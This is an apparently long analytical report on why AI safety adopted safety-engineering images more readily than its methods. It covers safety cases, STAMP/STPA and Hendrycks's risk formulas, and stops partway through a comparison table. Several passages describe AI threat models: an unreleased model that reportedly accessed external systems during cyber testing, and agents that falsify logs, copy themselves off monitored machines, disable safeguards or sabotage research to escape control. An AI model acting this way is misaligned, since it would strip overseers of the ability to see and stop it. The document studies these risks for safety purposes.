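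Heidy Khlaaf connected the two groups. She co-wrote the 2020 report while working at Adelard, helped write the 2021 templates, and later led the hazard analysis of Codex and wrote about assurance while at Trail of Bits. Her career suggests that the idea of safety cases was available to AI developers who wanted to use it.

The frontier safety policies that developers began to publish in late 2023 set general rules for safeguards. A safety case would explain why a particular model, with its safeguards, is safe enough under such a policy. The UK's AI Security Institute later recommended safety cases as a way to implement these policies.

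In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The frameworks' proposals for reducing risk relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. They preferred using an independent component that engineers understand well to check what the model does.

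### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook signs that it isn't. Analysts using STPA instead start by asking how the system could cause a loss. In a 2014 mailing list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported that Leveson also worried that regulators who read a company's argument may adopt its way of thinking instead of acting as adversaries.

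The best-known bad safety case was for a Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him as saying it was essentially a "paperwork" exercise.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It says the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's own advice was less hostile to safety cases and aimed at writing them better. He wanted people to remember that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". The accident shows that a safety case can give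 false comfort, but it doesn't show that the air force would have found the danger without one.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. If engineers begin earlier, they can still change the design when the argument doesn't work. The hospital's managers, for example, could learn from a draft that the argument depends entirely on the nurse, and redesign her screen before buying the model.

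Peter Ladkin, who replied to Rae in the same thread, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post to the list, describes companies that presented the same material to aviation certifiers and to assessors of safety cases, and reports no systematic bias among the assessors. These are informal observations by practitioners, but they raise a fair question, because someone who wants a product approved has a reason to favor good news under any system. To show that safety cases make the bias worse, critics would need to compare them with another method.

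Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Leveson about the danger and name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards of assurance. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they require stricter arguments and want authors to record "defeaters", which are doubts attached to particular steps. Someone at the hospital might attach this doubt to claim 2: "Nurses stop checking when nearly every ranking is right." The safety case's authors would have to refute it or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The doubt stays in the document, so a later reviewer can see that somebody considered it and judge the answer. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion.

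Another safeguard is to ask how much a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose the managers think there is a 50% chance that nurses check carefully at night. Nurses who do might have a 90% chance of correcting at least 45 of the 50 rankings in the exercise. Nurses who relax at night might still have an 80% chance, because they pay attention during a drill. A good result should then raise the managers' confidence that the nurses are careful at night only from 50% to about 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)), though the exercise looked like strong evidence because nobody had asked how careless nurses would score.

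Recording doubts helps only with those somebody has thought of. The people who write a safety case are in a poor position to think of the doubts they would least like to answer, so independent challenge matters. An emergency nurse from another hospital, paid to find the weakest step, would probably have questioned the exercise at once. Even so, Hobbs reports research that found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

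Bloomfield and Rushby also require that the writers of a finished argument be unable to conceive of new information that would change their judgment. This standard is hard to meet for a learned model. Burton writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect argument will never be possible at the design stage, so developers must keep monitoring performance in the field. Burton's view seems more realistic for a model that changes every month, though the hospital could still use the stricter standard to find gaps.

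### Frontier AI since 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reported that academics, governments and developers were increasingly interested in safety cases, but that it was unclear what one would look like for the most advanced models. The greatest difficulty is probably that software's hazards depend on where people use it. For this reason, US aviation authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its uses, and so can't complete the first five of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps. They suggest working through representative applications in detail, and asking which general claims about a model would most help the companies that build products with it.

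*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise insists on sensitivity to context, for both general-purpose and narrow models, and covers both the technology and the people around it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) found that safety cases had become prominent in leading developers' policies and international research agendas, but judged that alignment researchers' work on them had significant limitations, even when it drew explicitly on assurance researchers' experience. The experts consulted for the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* disagreed about how much safety cases would improve frontier AI, and thought comprehensive ones for catastrophic risks were unlikely for at least four years.

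AISI planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control. For the models of the time, it thought that a simple argument was enough for certain severe risks, namely that tests show the model lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. The Codex analysts had reasoned in the same way when they rated some hazards "improbable". This argument depends on the tests being reliable, and it no longer holds once a new model has the missing ability.

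In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. The developer of such a model could no longer argue simply that it is unable to attack other computers. AISI's definition of a safety case covers training as well as deployment, so a developer could be asked to justify a run like OpenAI's before starting it, when there is no evidence yet about the finished model.

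## Safety engineering in AI risk surveys and textbooks

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explained safety engineering ideas such as hazards, fail-safes and safety culture to people who study existential risks, or "x-risks", which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought the field relied on "inchoate hazard analysis" and offered concepts that had served dozens of other industries. A related series of forum posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, made a "sociotechnical systems view" one of its three pillars.

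An exercise in Hendrycks's part of a research training program asked for summaries of two of the posts, and Kay answered it in *SERI MATS*. Later, a participant in a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, gave beginners a talk, *Intro to Safety Engineering*, on risk equations, FMEA, fault trees and STAMP.

The fullest treatment is a 62-page chapter by Hendrycks in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2024 textbook that expands on much of the 2022 paper. He describes AI safety as a special case of safety engineering. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) begins its chapter on safety with background on safety engineering.

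### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika break the risk from a hazard into three factors:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. A chemical company can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, so the formula is a reminder of them rather than a way to calculate risk. The textbook divides hazard into probability and severity.

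The reminder is useful because managers at the hypothetical hospital might otherwise think only of improving the triage model. The formula would prompt them to consider having nurses assess some patients without the model (less exposure), or checking everyone's pulse and blood pressure every half hour so that a low ranking does less harm (less vulnerability).

The definition of a hazard is less helpful. Hendrycks and Mazeika define it as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" and cite Leveson's book, but she defines a hazard as a state of the system. Their definition counts chemicals in a sealed tank as a hazard, whereas Leveson's counts the release of the chemicals. The textbook's example is a shark, which remains a hazard even if nobody goes in the water. An analyst who looks for sources of danger at the hospital might list only the model and never write down that an urgent patient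 must not wait too long.

The factors also change meaning when Hendrycks applies them to AI. In his example of a slippery floor, the person who might fall is vulnerable. When he matches the factors to research areas, the AI is vulnerable, and researchers should make it less so to attack. He also suggests that giving a more accurate objective to a system that games its objective can reduce "our vulnerability" to it, but this seems to reduce the hazard instead. A developer could therefore claim to have addressed all three factors without doing anything outside the model.

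### When the factors affect each other

The formula works best when the hazard stays the same whatever people do about it. A chemical is equally toxic whether or not workers wear gloves, but people respond to an AI system's behavior. Suppose the triage model ranks 2% of urgent patients too low and nurses miss a quarter of those mistakes, so 0.5% of urgent patients wait too long. The vendor then halves the model's error rate to 1%. If the nurses trust the better model more and miss 60% of its mistakes, 0.6% of urgent patients wait too long. The risk has grown even though the hazard has shrunk, whereas Hendrycks says that reducing any factor reduces the risk. He describes the same kind of complacency later in the chapter but does not return to the formula.

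A capable agent would be a harder case, because it might gain access to more computers (raising exposure) or disable the safeguards (raising vulnerability). All three factors would then depend on what the agent was trying to do. Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that multiplying the factors already allows for interaction between them. The formula would then still be useful as a list of things to consider, but an analyst could not use it to tell whether improving one factor reduced the overall risk.

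The textbook also extends the formula by dividing by the "ability to cope", or how well people could recover. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so it concludes that the risk is "limitlessly great". Taken literally, this would make the formula useless for existential risks, the textbook's main concern, because cutting the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would leave the risk infinite. Elsewhere, Hendrycks sensibly ignores this and suggests aiming for less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century.

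Varshney taught a different approach in a May 2022 talk. In his slides (IBM Research, 2022), he keeps his distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Students therefore learn at the start that they may have no probability to put into a formula. Hendrycks gives a similar warning near the end of his chapter, when he discusses rare events.

### Nines of reliability

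Engineers often count reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. The two percentages look alike, but the second system fails a tenth as often. The difference becomes obvious over many uses. If each use is independent, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is pⁿ:

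| Reliability | Nines | Average number of uses up to the first failure | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 90% |

The number of nines doesn't measure whether failures are independent, which matters a great deal. Suppose 100 hospitals each use the triage model 1,000 times, and it is 99% reliable overall. If its failures are spread at random, practically every hospital will see some. If they all happen at one hospital, whose records always arrive late, that hospital will see 1,000 failures and the other 99 will see none.

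Hendrycks warns that nines measure probability, not severity. A game-playing program and a self-driving car can both have three nines, but the car's mistakes are much more dangerous. The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. Hendrycks describes reliability as the probability that an adverse event will not happen, but engineers measure it against the specification. The Mars lander's software met its specification, so counting nines against it would not have predicted the crash.

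The hospital could redefine a failure as an urgent patient waiting too long, which would make its nines of reliability relevant to safety. But it would have to count those waits in the emergency department, because the vendor's accuracy tests do not measure them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use nines to argue that safety work on dangerous systems remains valuable. They say that if a failure would end civilization, one more nine makes civilization last ten times as long on average. They admit that their model is simplistic, and it ignores every other threat. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of ending civilization each year and everything else together has a 0.5% chance. Civilization would then last about 67 years on average. Adding a nine would cut the danger from AI to 0.1% a year and raise the average to about 167 years. That is two and a half times as long, which is still a very large benefit but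 well short of tenfold.

### Design principles and component failures

The 2022 paper lists seven principles of safe design, and the textbook lists eight. Both include redundancy, defense in depth, transparency, fail-safes, separation of duties (so that nobody can misuse the whole system alone) and least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. The paper also lists loose coupling, while the textbook adds negative feedback, which counteracts a change before it grows out of control, and antifragility, the ability to grow stronger from setbacks.

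Hendrycks points out that these principles can conflict. An antifragile AI would have to keep learning while in use, and he cites the chatbot Tay as a warning. The hospital's monthly retraining was also meant to let the model learn from experience, but the model learned to treat chest pain as less urgent.

He is less careful when he combines layers of defense with nines. He says it is often reasonable to assume that each new layer removes 90% of the remaining risk, and gives three examples: training a model to reject harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and monitoring it with other AIs. Three such layers would provide three nines. But if a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, as with the hospital's three checks, the three layers provide slightly less than two. Failures in the first two layers could easily share a cause, since both layers depend on training the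 same model.

The textbook then divides accident models into two groups. Hendrycks classes the Swiss cheese model, the bow tie and fault trees as "component failure" models, and says safety engineers largely consider them "overly simplistic and outdated". This is close to Leveson's view, but Qureshi, for example, still recommends models of this type for relatively simple systems. Hendrycks's Swiss cheese drawing shows safety culture as one slice among several, whereas Reason would have expected a poor safety culture to make holes in all the slices. Hendrycks later says culture affects the whole system.

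He explains well what these models miss. Besides accidents in which nothing fails, he describes software that ranks advertisements by how often people click on them. People click more on whatever is at the top. If the software doesn't correct enough for this effect, it may keep an irrelevant advertisement at the top because it gets so many clicks. No single event starts this feedback loop, so searching for a root cause would be futile. The triage model's rankings influence its future training data in much the same way.

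### How faithful is the account of STAMP?

Hendrycks gets the main ideas of STAMP right, including the hierarchy of constraints, the operators' need for an accurate process model, and how a safety structure can deteriorate over time.

He mistakenly describes safety constraints as "the set of unsafe conditions which must be avoided", but those conditions are the hazards, and a constraint is a requirement to prevent one. A bigger problem is that his comparison of old and new assumptions about accidents omits two of the seven lessons from Leveson that Dobbe used. One is that reliable software is not necessarily safe, which seems an odd omission from a book about AI. The other is that probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk, which might call into question the start of the chapter, where he multiplies probability by severity.

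Hendrycks covers STPA in one short paragraph and says it includes identifying hazards and "constructing a control structure to mitigate their effects". This wording makes the control structure sound like a safeguard, but in the STPA handbook it is a diagram of who controls what, which analysts use to look for unsafe control actions. The paragraph omits those actions and the scenarios that could cause them, so a reader could not use it to carry out the method.

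The main text of the 2022 paper mentions STAMP only in the title of a reference, though the paper reproduces a control structure adapted from Leveson. It uses the systems view mainly to argue about which research is worthwhile. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that researchers should not have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure, because many causes are indirect. For instance, cheaper safety features make it more likely that future developers will include them. This is true, but researchers could use the same argument to justify almost any project. System safety analysts also accept indirect causes, but they still have to trace how each one could weaken a constraint.

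A commenter on *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, the third of the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts, doubted that systems theory applies to superintelligent AI. The commenter argued that people improve ordinary systems by trial and error, while a misaligned AI might kill everyone on the first try. They also thought the theory assumes that a "better entity" controls a worse one, as a government controls companies. The second point misunderstands control, since a relief valve can keep a chemical reactor safe without being better than the reactor in any general sense. But human controllers do need to know the state of the process, and a system that deceived them could hide it.

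### Tail events and black swans

A tail event is a very rare event with very large effects. One of the textbook's graphs shows the effect of adding a single event with an impact of 10,000 to a large collection of minor ones. The median impact stays at about 3, but the mean rises from about 4 to about 14. A mean calculated before that event would have been far too low.

Small errors in a probability can also reverse a decision. Hendrycks imagines a bet that pays $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and costs $10,000 in the other. The bet gains an average of $4.99, but if the chance of losing is really 0.3%, it loses an average of $15.05. The break-even point is about 0.15%, and nobody could estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster that precisely. Hendrycks therefore advises people to consider the extremes as well as the average, and not to wait for better data before doing safety work,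 because most new observations will be of ordinary events.

This is good advice, and it resembles Leveson's preference for worst-case analysis. But an accident that surprises a system's designers can have a common cause. The Mars lander's engineers expected the spurious signals from its legs, and ambulance patients routinely reach the hospital before their records do.

Hendrycks defines a "black swan" as a tail event that was "largely unpredictable to most people" beforehand. This definition covers events that some experts predicted, such as the 2008 financial crisis. It also makes it easier for a developer to call an accident a black swan when asking the right people would have revealed the danger. To find such dangers early, he recommends "what if" games, scanning for future threats, stress tests and red teaming. STPA would belong on this list, since its purpose is to find accidents before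 they happen.

### What readers learn to do

The paper's main text and the textbook chapter cover these ideas in different depth:

| Idea | 2022 paper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Risk formula | Explained | Explained, with AI examples |
| Nines of reliability | Explained | Explained, with limits |
| Design principles | Seven, briefly explained | Eight, explained with AI examples |
| Swiss cheese, bow tie, fault trees | Not covered | Explained |
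| High-reliability organizations | Cited | Explained, with criticisms |
| STAMP | Named in a reference | Explained |
| STPA | Not covered | Named |
| Tail events | Tail risk defined | Explained at length |
| Full analysis of one system | No | No |

The paper's running example is anomaly detection, the use of software to notice unusual inputs or behavior. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to nearly every concept they introduce, such as by describing how it can add a layer of defense or trigger a fail-safe. They also show that researchers can improve it without making models much more capable in general. They care about this because more capable models can be more dangerous. The example helps researchers explain why anomaly detection is worth studying, but it does not analyze how a particular system could hurt someone. Similarly, the "X-Risk Sheets" in the paper's appendix are meant to help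 researchers analyze their own safety papers.

The textbook comes closest to an analysis when it draws a bow tie diagram for an AI that games its objective, with preventive measures on one side and measures to limit the damage on the other. It does not say what the AI is for or who uses it. The review questions in *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, on the book's website, ask what the two sides of a bow tie represent and why component failure models do not suit complex systems, but they do not ask students to draw a bow tie.

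It would be unfair to expect a survey to train practitioners, and Hendrycks wrote for readers from any background. The chapter's web page, *Safety Engineering* (Hendrycks, 2024), recommends Leveson's and Perrow's books for further reading. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* includes a worked example of designing an industrial robot for safety.

The defense is weaker when applied to the textbook's choice of examples. Hendrycks illustrates bow ties and fault trees with diagrams, then says that safety engineers largely consider both outdated. He gives no example of STPA, which follows the approach he prefers. A student could finish the chapter better prepared to use bow ties and fault trees than STPA.

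Courses for engineers show that a worked example can be short. One slide in a 2016 system safety course on MIT OpenCourseWare contains part of an FMEA for a bridge crane. It shows that if the main hoist motor stops because of bad bearings or a power loss, the brake holds the load still and nobody can raise or lower it. In *Safety*, a 2023 lecture in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning in Production course, students are expected to "apply hazard analysis" and suggest safety assurance strategies for a specific project. However, the lecture's definition of safety begins with preventing failures and malfunctions, so students who relied on that alone might miss an accident like the Mars lander's.

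## Why AI safety took up the images of safety engineering more readily than its methods

Between 2016 and 2023, many AI safety authors borrowed ideas that fit in a drawing or a phrase, such as slices of cheese, nines of reliability and "normal accidents". Fewer borrowed the procedures safety engineers use to analyze systems. Some people complained about this at the time. *AI Risk and Engineering Practice*, a blog post from April 2023, pointed to the large literature on failures of reactors, aircraft and traffic control, and reported little sign that the AI safety community had "seriously engaged with and digested much of that work".

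### How far the claim is true

Three kinds of evidence could support or refute the claim. Citations show whether authors knew the engineering literature, and worked analyses show whether they used its methods. Documents such as hazard logs show whether an organization used those methods while building something. A hazard log records each known hazard, who is responsible for it and what they have done about it.

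*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites nothing by Leveson, Reason or Perrow. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues cites Leveson, but it uses Reason's Swiss cheese model without citing him. Citations are weak evidence of whether AI safety adopted the methods, since an author can cite a book on hazard analysis without ever doing a hazard analysis.

Some work did apply safety engineering methods to AI, including the hazard table for Codex, the FMEA and STPA of text-to-image models, and the safety case for a pedestrian braking system. Qi and colleagues also found 31 papers that combined STPA with learning systems. But engineers and assurance researchers wrote most of this work, and few of them belonged to the groups that called their subject "AI safety" in 2016.

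Hardly any hazard logs for advanced AI models are public. OpenAI's published analysis of Codex, for instance, contains only three sample hazards. Companies can keep these logs private, so the lack of public ones is weak evidence that they don't exist.

The claim therefore holds fairly well for authors who wrote about alignment and the most advanced models, but poorly for engineers who worked on learned components in cars and aircraft. Drawings are likely to spread faster than methods in any field, because anyone can copy a drawing in a minute, whereas STPA takes training. This explains part of the difference, but it is harder to explain why so few AI safety authors moved on from the drawing to a procedure in seven years.

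### What the 2025 literature review counted

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the best argument against the claim in *AI Safety for Everyone*, where they write of the field's "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices". They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on November 1, 2023, so it covers almost exactly the period of this report. They found 2,666 papers, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. After reading them all, they kept 383, about one in seven.

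When the papers were sorted by the risk each one addressed, the largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, and the third with systems whose developers had misunderstood the requirements. The smallest concerned "undesirable behavior", which includes theoretical work on agents that resist correction and on existential risk. The most common type of contribution was an algorithm tested in experiments.

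These counts support the review's main conclusion, that most peer-reviewed research on AI safety concerns practical problems rather than human extinction. The evidence that this research has roots in engineering is weaker because it rests on resemblance. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that work on accurate and robust classifiers "reflects the core concerns of reliability engineering", and they compare simulations for training agents to flight simulators. But researchers in two fields can work on similar problems without reading each other's work. The review doesn't report how many of the 383 papers cite safety engineers or contain a hazard analysis.

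AI safety also most resembles safety engineering in its work on robustness, where the resemblance is least useful. By Leveson's standards, a field that mostly studies robust classifiers could be confusing reliability with safety. The search terms exaggerate this emphasis because they included "robust", although the reviewers did drop papers without a clear safety motive.

The review could also have missed some uses of engineering methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers about one narrow application that offered no broader lesson, which might rule out a hazard analysis of a single hospital's triage model. They left out online forums and most preprints. The closest match to a borrowed method in their results is a group of papers on design frameworks, some of which propose ways to work out a system's safety requirements.

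A better test would take fairly little work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh said they would release their annotated list of papers, and somebody could count the citations of Leveson, Reason and Perrow in those papers, and then count the hazard tables.

### Systems without a stated use

AI safety writers may have adopted engineers' methods less readily because those methods need a system with defined limits and a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. If so, the methods should appear in writing about systems with one job but not in writing about systems with many.

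Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, contrasts how safety engineers and machine learning researchers begin their work. Safety engineers first define the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, which for a self-driving truck might be a freeway. They divide the domain into scenarios and analyze the hazards in each before they design the system. Machine learning researchers traditionally start by collecting as much data from as many sources as they can, often data that other people gathered for another purpose. Nobody can then be sure that the data cover the conditions in which people will use the model.

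Dietterich thinks developers can fix this for a system with a known domain. They can collect data deliberately for every scenario, and then check that the model behaves sensibly between the examples it learned from. If x₁ and x₂ are neighboring examples and f is the model, he suggests measuring how far f departs from a straight line between them:

max over α in [0, 1] of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

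Suppose the hypothetical hospital's model scores urgency from 0 to 10, and gives 2 to a patient with a heart rate of 90 and 4 to an otherwise identical one with a heart rate of 110. A straight line between those scores gives 3 at a heart rate of 100. If the model gives 9, the gap is 6, and somebody should find out why. Dietterich warns that the method for computing this gap may not work on large models. The method also would not reveal the problem with blank records unless somebody had listed "the record arrives late" as a scenario.

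Dietterich says general-purpose AI has no defined domain "except in narrow vertical applications". He adds that the technology changes so often, along with the system's scope and possible harms, that even a finished analysis would soon be out of date. In *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) likewise consider the breadth of general-purpose models a barrier to assuring them for narrow, safety-critical uses, and suggest that smaller, specialized models may be easier to assure.

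The pattern of use fits this explanation quite well, since much of the applied work concerns cars, autopilots and braking systems. But the explanation fits the early years less well. Few people could use a general-purpose language model in 2016, and the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* has one job in one kind of building. A safety engineer could have quickly drawn up a hazard table for it, but Amodei and colleagues did not.

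Hazard analysis is harder and less complete when a system has no defined purpose, but it is still possible, because analysts have found ways to limit its scope. Khlaaf and colleagues began with what Codex could and could not do. Rismani and colleagues chose one filmmaker with one task. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider where people deploy a system, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do, all of which a company can write down even if it can't list every use.

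### Labor and access

Another explanation is that a hazard analysis takes many hours and requires information about the product that outsiders may not have. If this is right, hazard analyses would come from people inside companies, and outsiders would produce drawings and lists.

Coldicutt and colleagues provide some support in their work for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds engineering safety research. Drawing on a review of 333 sources, they found that organizations buying AI tools often lack the information to assess risks meaningfully, because suppliers don't reveal where the training data came from or how much human labor a supposedly automated system needs. The hospital would have this problem if its vendor refused to explain how the model treats blank fields.

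The Codex analysis also fits, since it took place at OpenAI. But the failure catalogue by Kumar and colleagues is a list, even though it came partly from inside Microsoft. Conversely, Rismani and colleagues analyzed text-to-image models without detailed information about any of them. Their partial STPA took the lead author 30 to 36 hours, far less time than most research papers take.

Cost is an especially poor explanation for the behavior of the leading developers. They had the staff, the money and complete access to their own models, yet in the safety frameworks of four of them, Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards. Cost could still have deterred them if they expected little in return, so the important question is what they expected to gain.

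### Separate training, venues and rewards

AI safety and safety engineering might have had too little contact. If so, the methods should appear in work by people who moved from one field to the other, while authors who knew safety engineering only second-hand should borrow mainly its vocabulary.

The National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems reported "minimal interaction" between the machine learning and safety engineering communities. It treated their different methods, standards and cultures as its most important finding. It said machine learning researchers do not generally model whole systems, write formal specifications or carry out FMEA. They mostly study a learned component by itself.

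The National Academies committee illustrated the difference with error rates. The best vision model it cited correctly labels 97.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. A safety-critical system commonly has to keep its error rate to one in a billion, which is 30 million times lower than the model's 3%. A machine learning researcher can publish a paper by reducing that 3% slightly, but a safety engineer has to assume that the component will often be wrong and design a system that stays safe anyway.

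Safety engineers, in turn, showed little interest in AI safety. According to the National Academies, people who work on safety-critical systems are skeptical of AI models, many of their standards do not directly address machine learning, and some explicitly forbid certain uses of it. Their methods for checking software rely on a written specification. A learned component has a set of training examples instead, so an engineer who wanted to help might not have known where to begin.

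The committee studied physical systems such as vehicles and power grids and did not focus on chatbots, so its "machine learning community" is much broader than the people who wrote about AI safety. It did not examine alignment researchers separately. Dietterich was a member of the committee, so his talk and its report are not independent evidence.

People who moved between the fields, such as Khlaaf and Alemzadeh, did bring methods with them. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry reviewed Hendrycks's online course and found its safety engineering approach especially valuable.

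Engineers could also bring a vocabulary other than Leveson's to AI safety. The forum post *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* defines a hazard as any object, situation or behavior that could cause harm, such as a loose cable on the floor. This definition is common in workplace safety, but it has the same drawback as the one Hendrycks and Mazeika used.

Lack of contact cannot be the whole explanation. Leveson's book is free online, and Hendrycks had cited it by 2021, but his 2024 textbook still gives STPA only one short paragraph. Alignment researchers may also have stayed away from engineers' conferences partly because they had already decided that engineers' methods would not help. The two fields were no longer completely separate by the time the National Academies committee met, since it was briefed by both Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Phil Koopman,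 who works on the safety of self-driving cars.

### Doubts about agents with goals of their own

Perhaps AI safety authors considered the methods and judged them unsuitable because an agent pursuing its own goal might try to get around a safeguard, unlike a pressure tank with a relief valve. If this judgment explains the gap, their writing should discuss the methods and give reasons for rejecting them, and those most worried about such agents should have borrowed the least.

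Some people interested in alignment read Leveson's book and decided that most of its concepts did not apply. They argued that STAMP describes levels of control, such as operators, managers and regulators, whereas alignment research often concerns a single neural network. The network may have levels of its own, but nobody has a good language for describing them in an advanced system or a way to control the ones in the middle. They also argued that constraints may not hold against an AI much more capable than people, a view Yampolskiy and Fox also held.

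These readers accepted some ideas from safety engineering. They thought that hierarchies of control suited questions about how society should govern AI, that STPA might help people design safety interlocks, and that Leveson's advice on safety culture applied to any dangerous activity.

Oliver Sourbut argued for wider use of her ideas in a 2026 essay with the same title as her book, *Engineering a Safer World*. He applies STAMP to "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. His diagram puts the AI agent and its user at the bottom, the company's research and monitoring above them, then the company's leaders, and finally society, including courts and regulators. At each level he asks how well a controller can sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and act:

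- An AI company senses what its agents do mainly through logs. An agent that falsifies the logs, or copies itself to a computer the company doesn't monitor, cuts off that information.
- A regulator may receive good information but have too few staff to understand it, or lobbyists may influence its decisions.
- The public may understand a danger and want to act, but lack the economic or political power to do so.

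Sourbut reports that he used one of Leveson's general diagrams as a starting point for risk modeling at the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. At least one government team therefore thought the method worth trying, although his essay shows a deliberately simplified diagram rather than the team's full analysis.

He also concedes the other side's main point, that a capable AI can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it, for example by sabotaging research or influencing politicians. This makes the problem partly one of security, in which the analyst has to expect an opponent.

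Both sides accept that Leveson's ideas suit companies and governments, and neither offers a way to use them inside a network. They disagree mostly about whether the system that matters is the institution or the network. The doubts seem justified for anyone who hopes to write a constraint into a model and rely on it. They are a weaker reason to ignore the company's controls, because an STPA analyst can include "the monitor does not stop the agent because the agent has changed the log" as a loss scenario. But a normal control structure shows who can do what, and the agent might gain new powers while it is running, so the analyst would also need to redraw the diagram for each power it could plausibly gain.

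The idea that safety engineering's methods are unsuited to AI does not explain very well why the field took them up less readily than the images before 2024. Few AI safety authors explicitly rejected the methods, and most didn't mention them at all. *Concrete Problems* dealt largely with ordinary accidents, where the objection is weakest. Hendrycks worries about existential risk from advanced AI, yet he borrowed more from safety engineering than almost anyone else in the field, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unsuitability were the reason.

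### No regulator asking for the documents

Engineers in other industries often write hazard analyses and safety cases because a law or standard requires them. Nobody demanded a safety case from language model developers in 2016, or for years afterwards. If the lack of a requirement explains why AI safety was slower to take up these methods, they should appear in regulated industries, and AI developers should adopt them soon after a regulator asks for them.

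Abdulkhaleq and colleagues applied STPA to an automated car partly to work within the vehicle standard. Dietterich writes that the "controller" that should keep general-purpose AI safe, meaning the responsible companies, governments and regulations, is poorly developed, and he lists competition between countries as part of the problem. Coldicutt and colleagues found that the European Union, the United States and China regulate AI in fundamentally different ways, and they expect little worldwide agreement soon. They suggest that large customers, rather than regulators, could ask for safety documents. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a triage model unless the vendor supplied a hazard analysis.

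A regulator would also have to know what to require. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report, raises the question of how to certify that an AI system meets a particular safety guarantee. Leveson would rather have company managers take responsibility for safety, with governments stepping in when managers will not or cannot. She also warns, in passages Sourbut quotes, that standards can take years to change and may fall behind the technology.

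The lack of regulation explains why developers published few hazard analyses better than it explains what researchers wrote, since no regulator tells a university researcher which accident model to use. OpenAI also had a hazard analysis of Codex done without any law requiring it, so a legal requirement isn't necessary for such work. Nor does a requirement ensure that the analysis is good, since the Nimrod safety case did not identify the main dangers.

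### Which explanations the evidence can separate

A self-driving car has a stated use, safety standards, trained safety engineers and a manufacturer with full access to the design. If engineers analyze its hazards, any of these could be the reason. Cases in which only some of the conditions hold are more informative:

| Case | Stated use | Law or standard requiring analysis | Analysts who knew the methods | Inside access | Method applied |
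|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental's automated car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex | Broad | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
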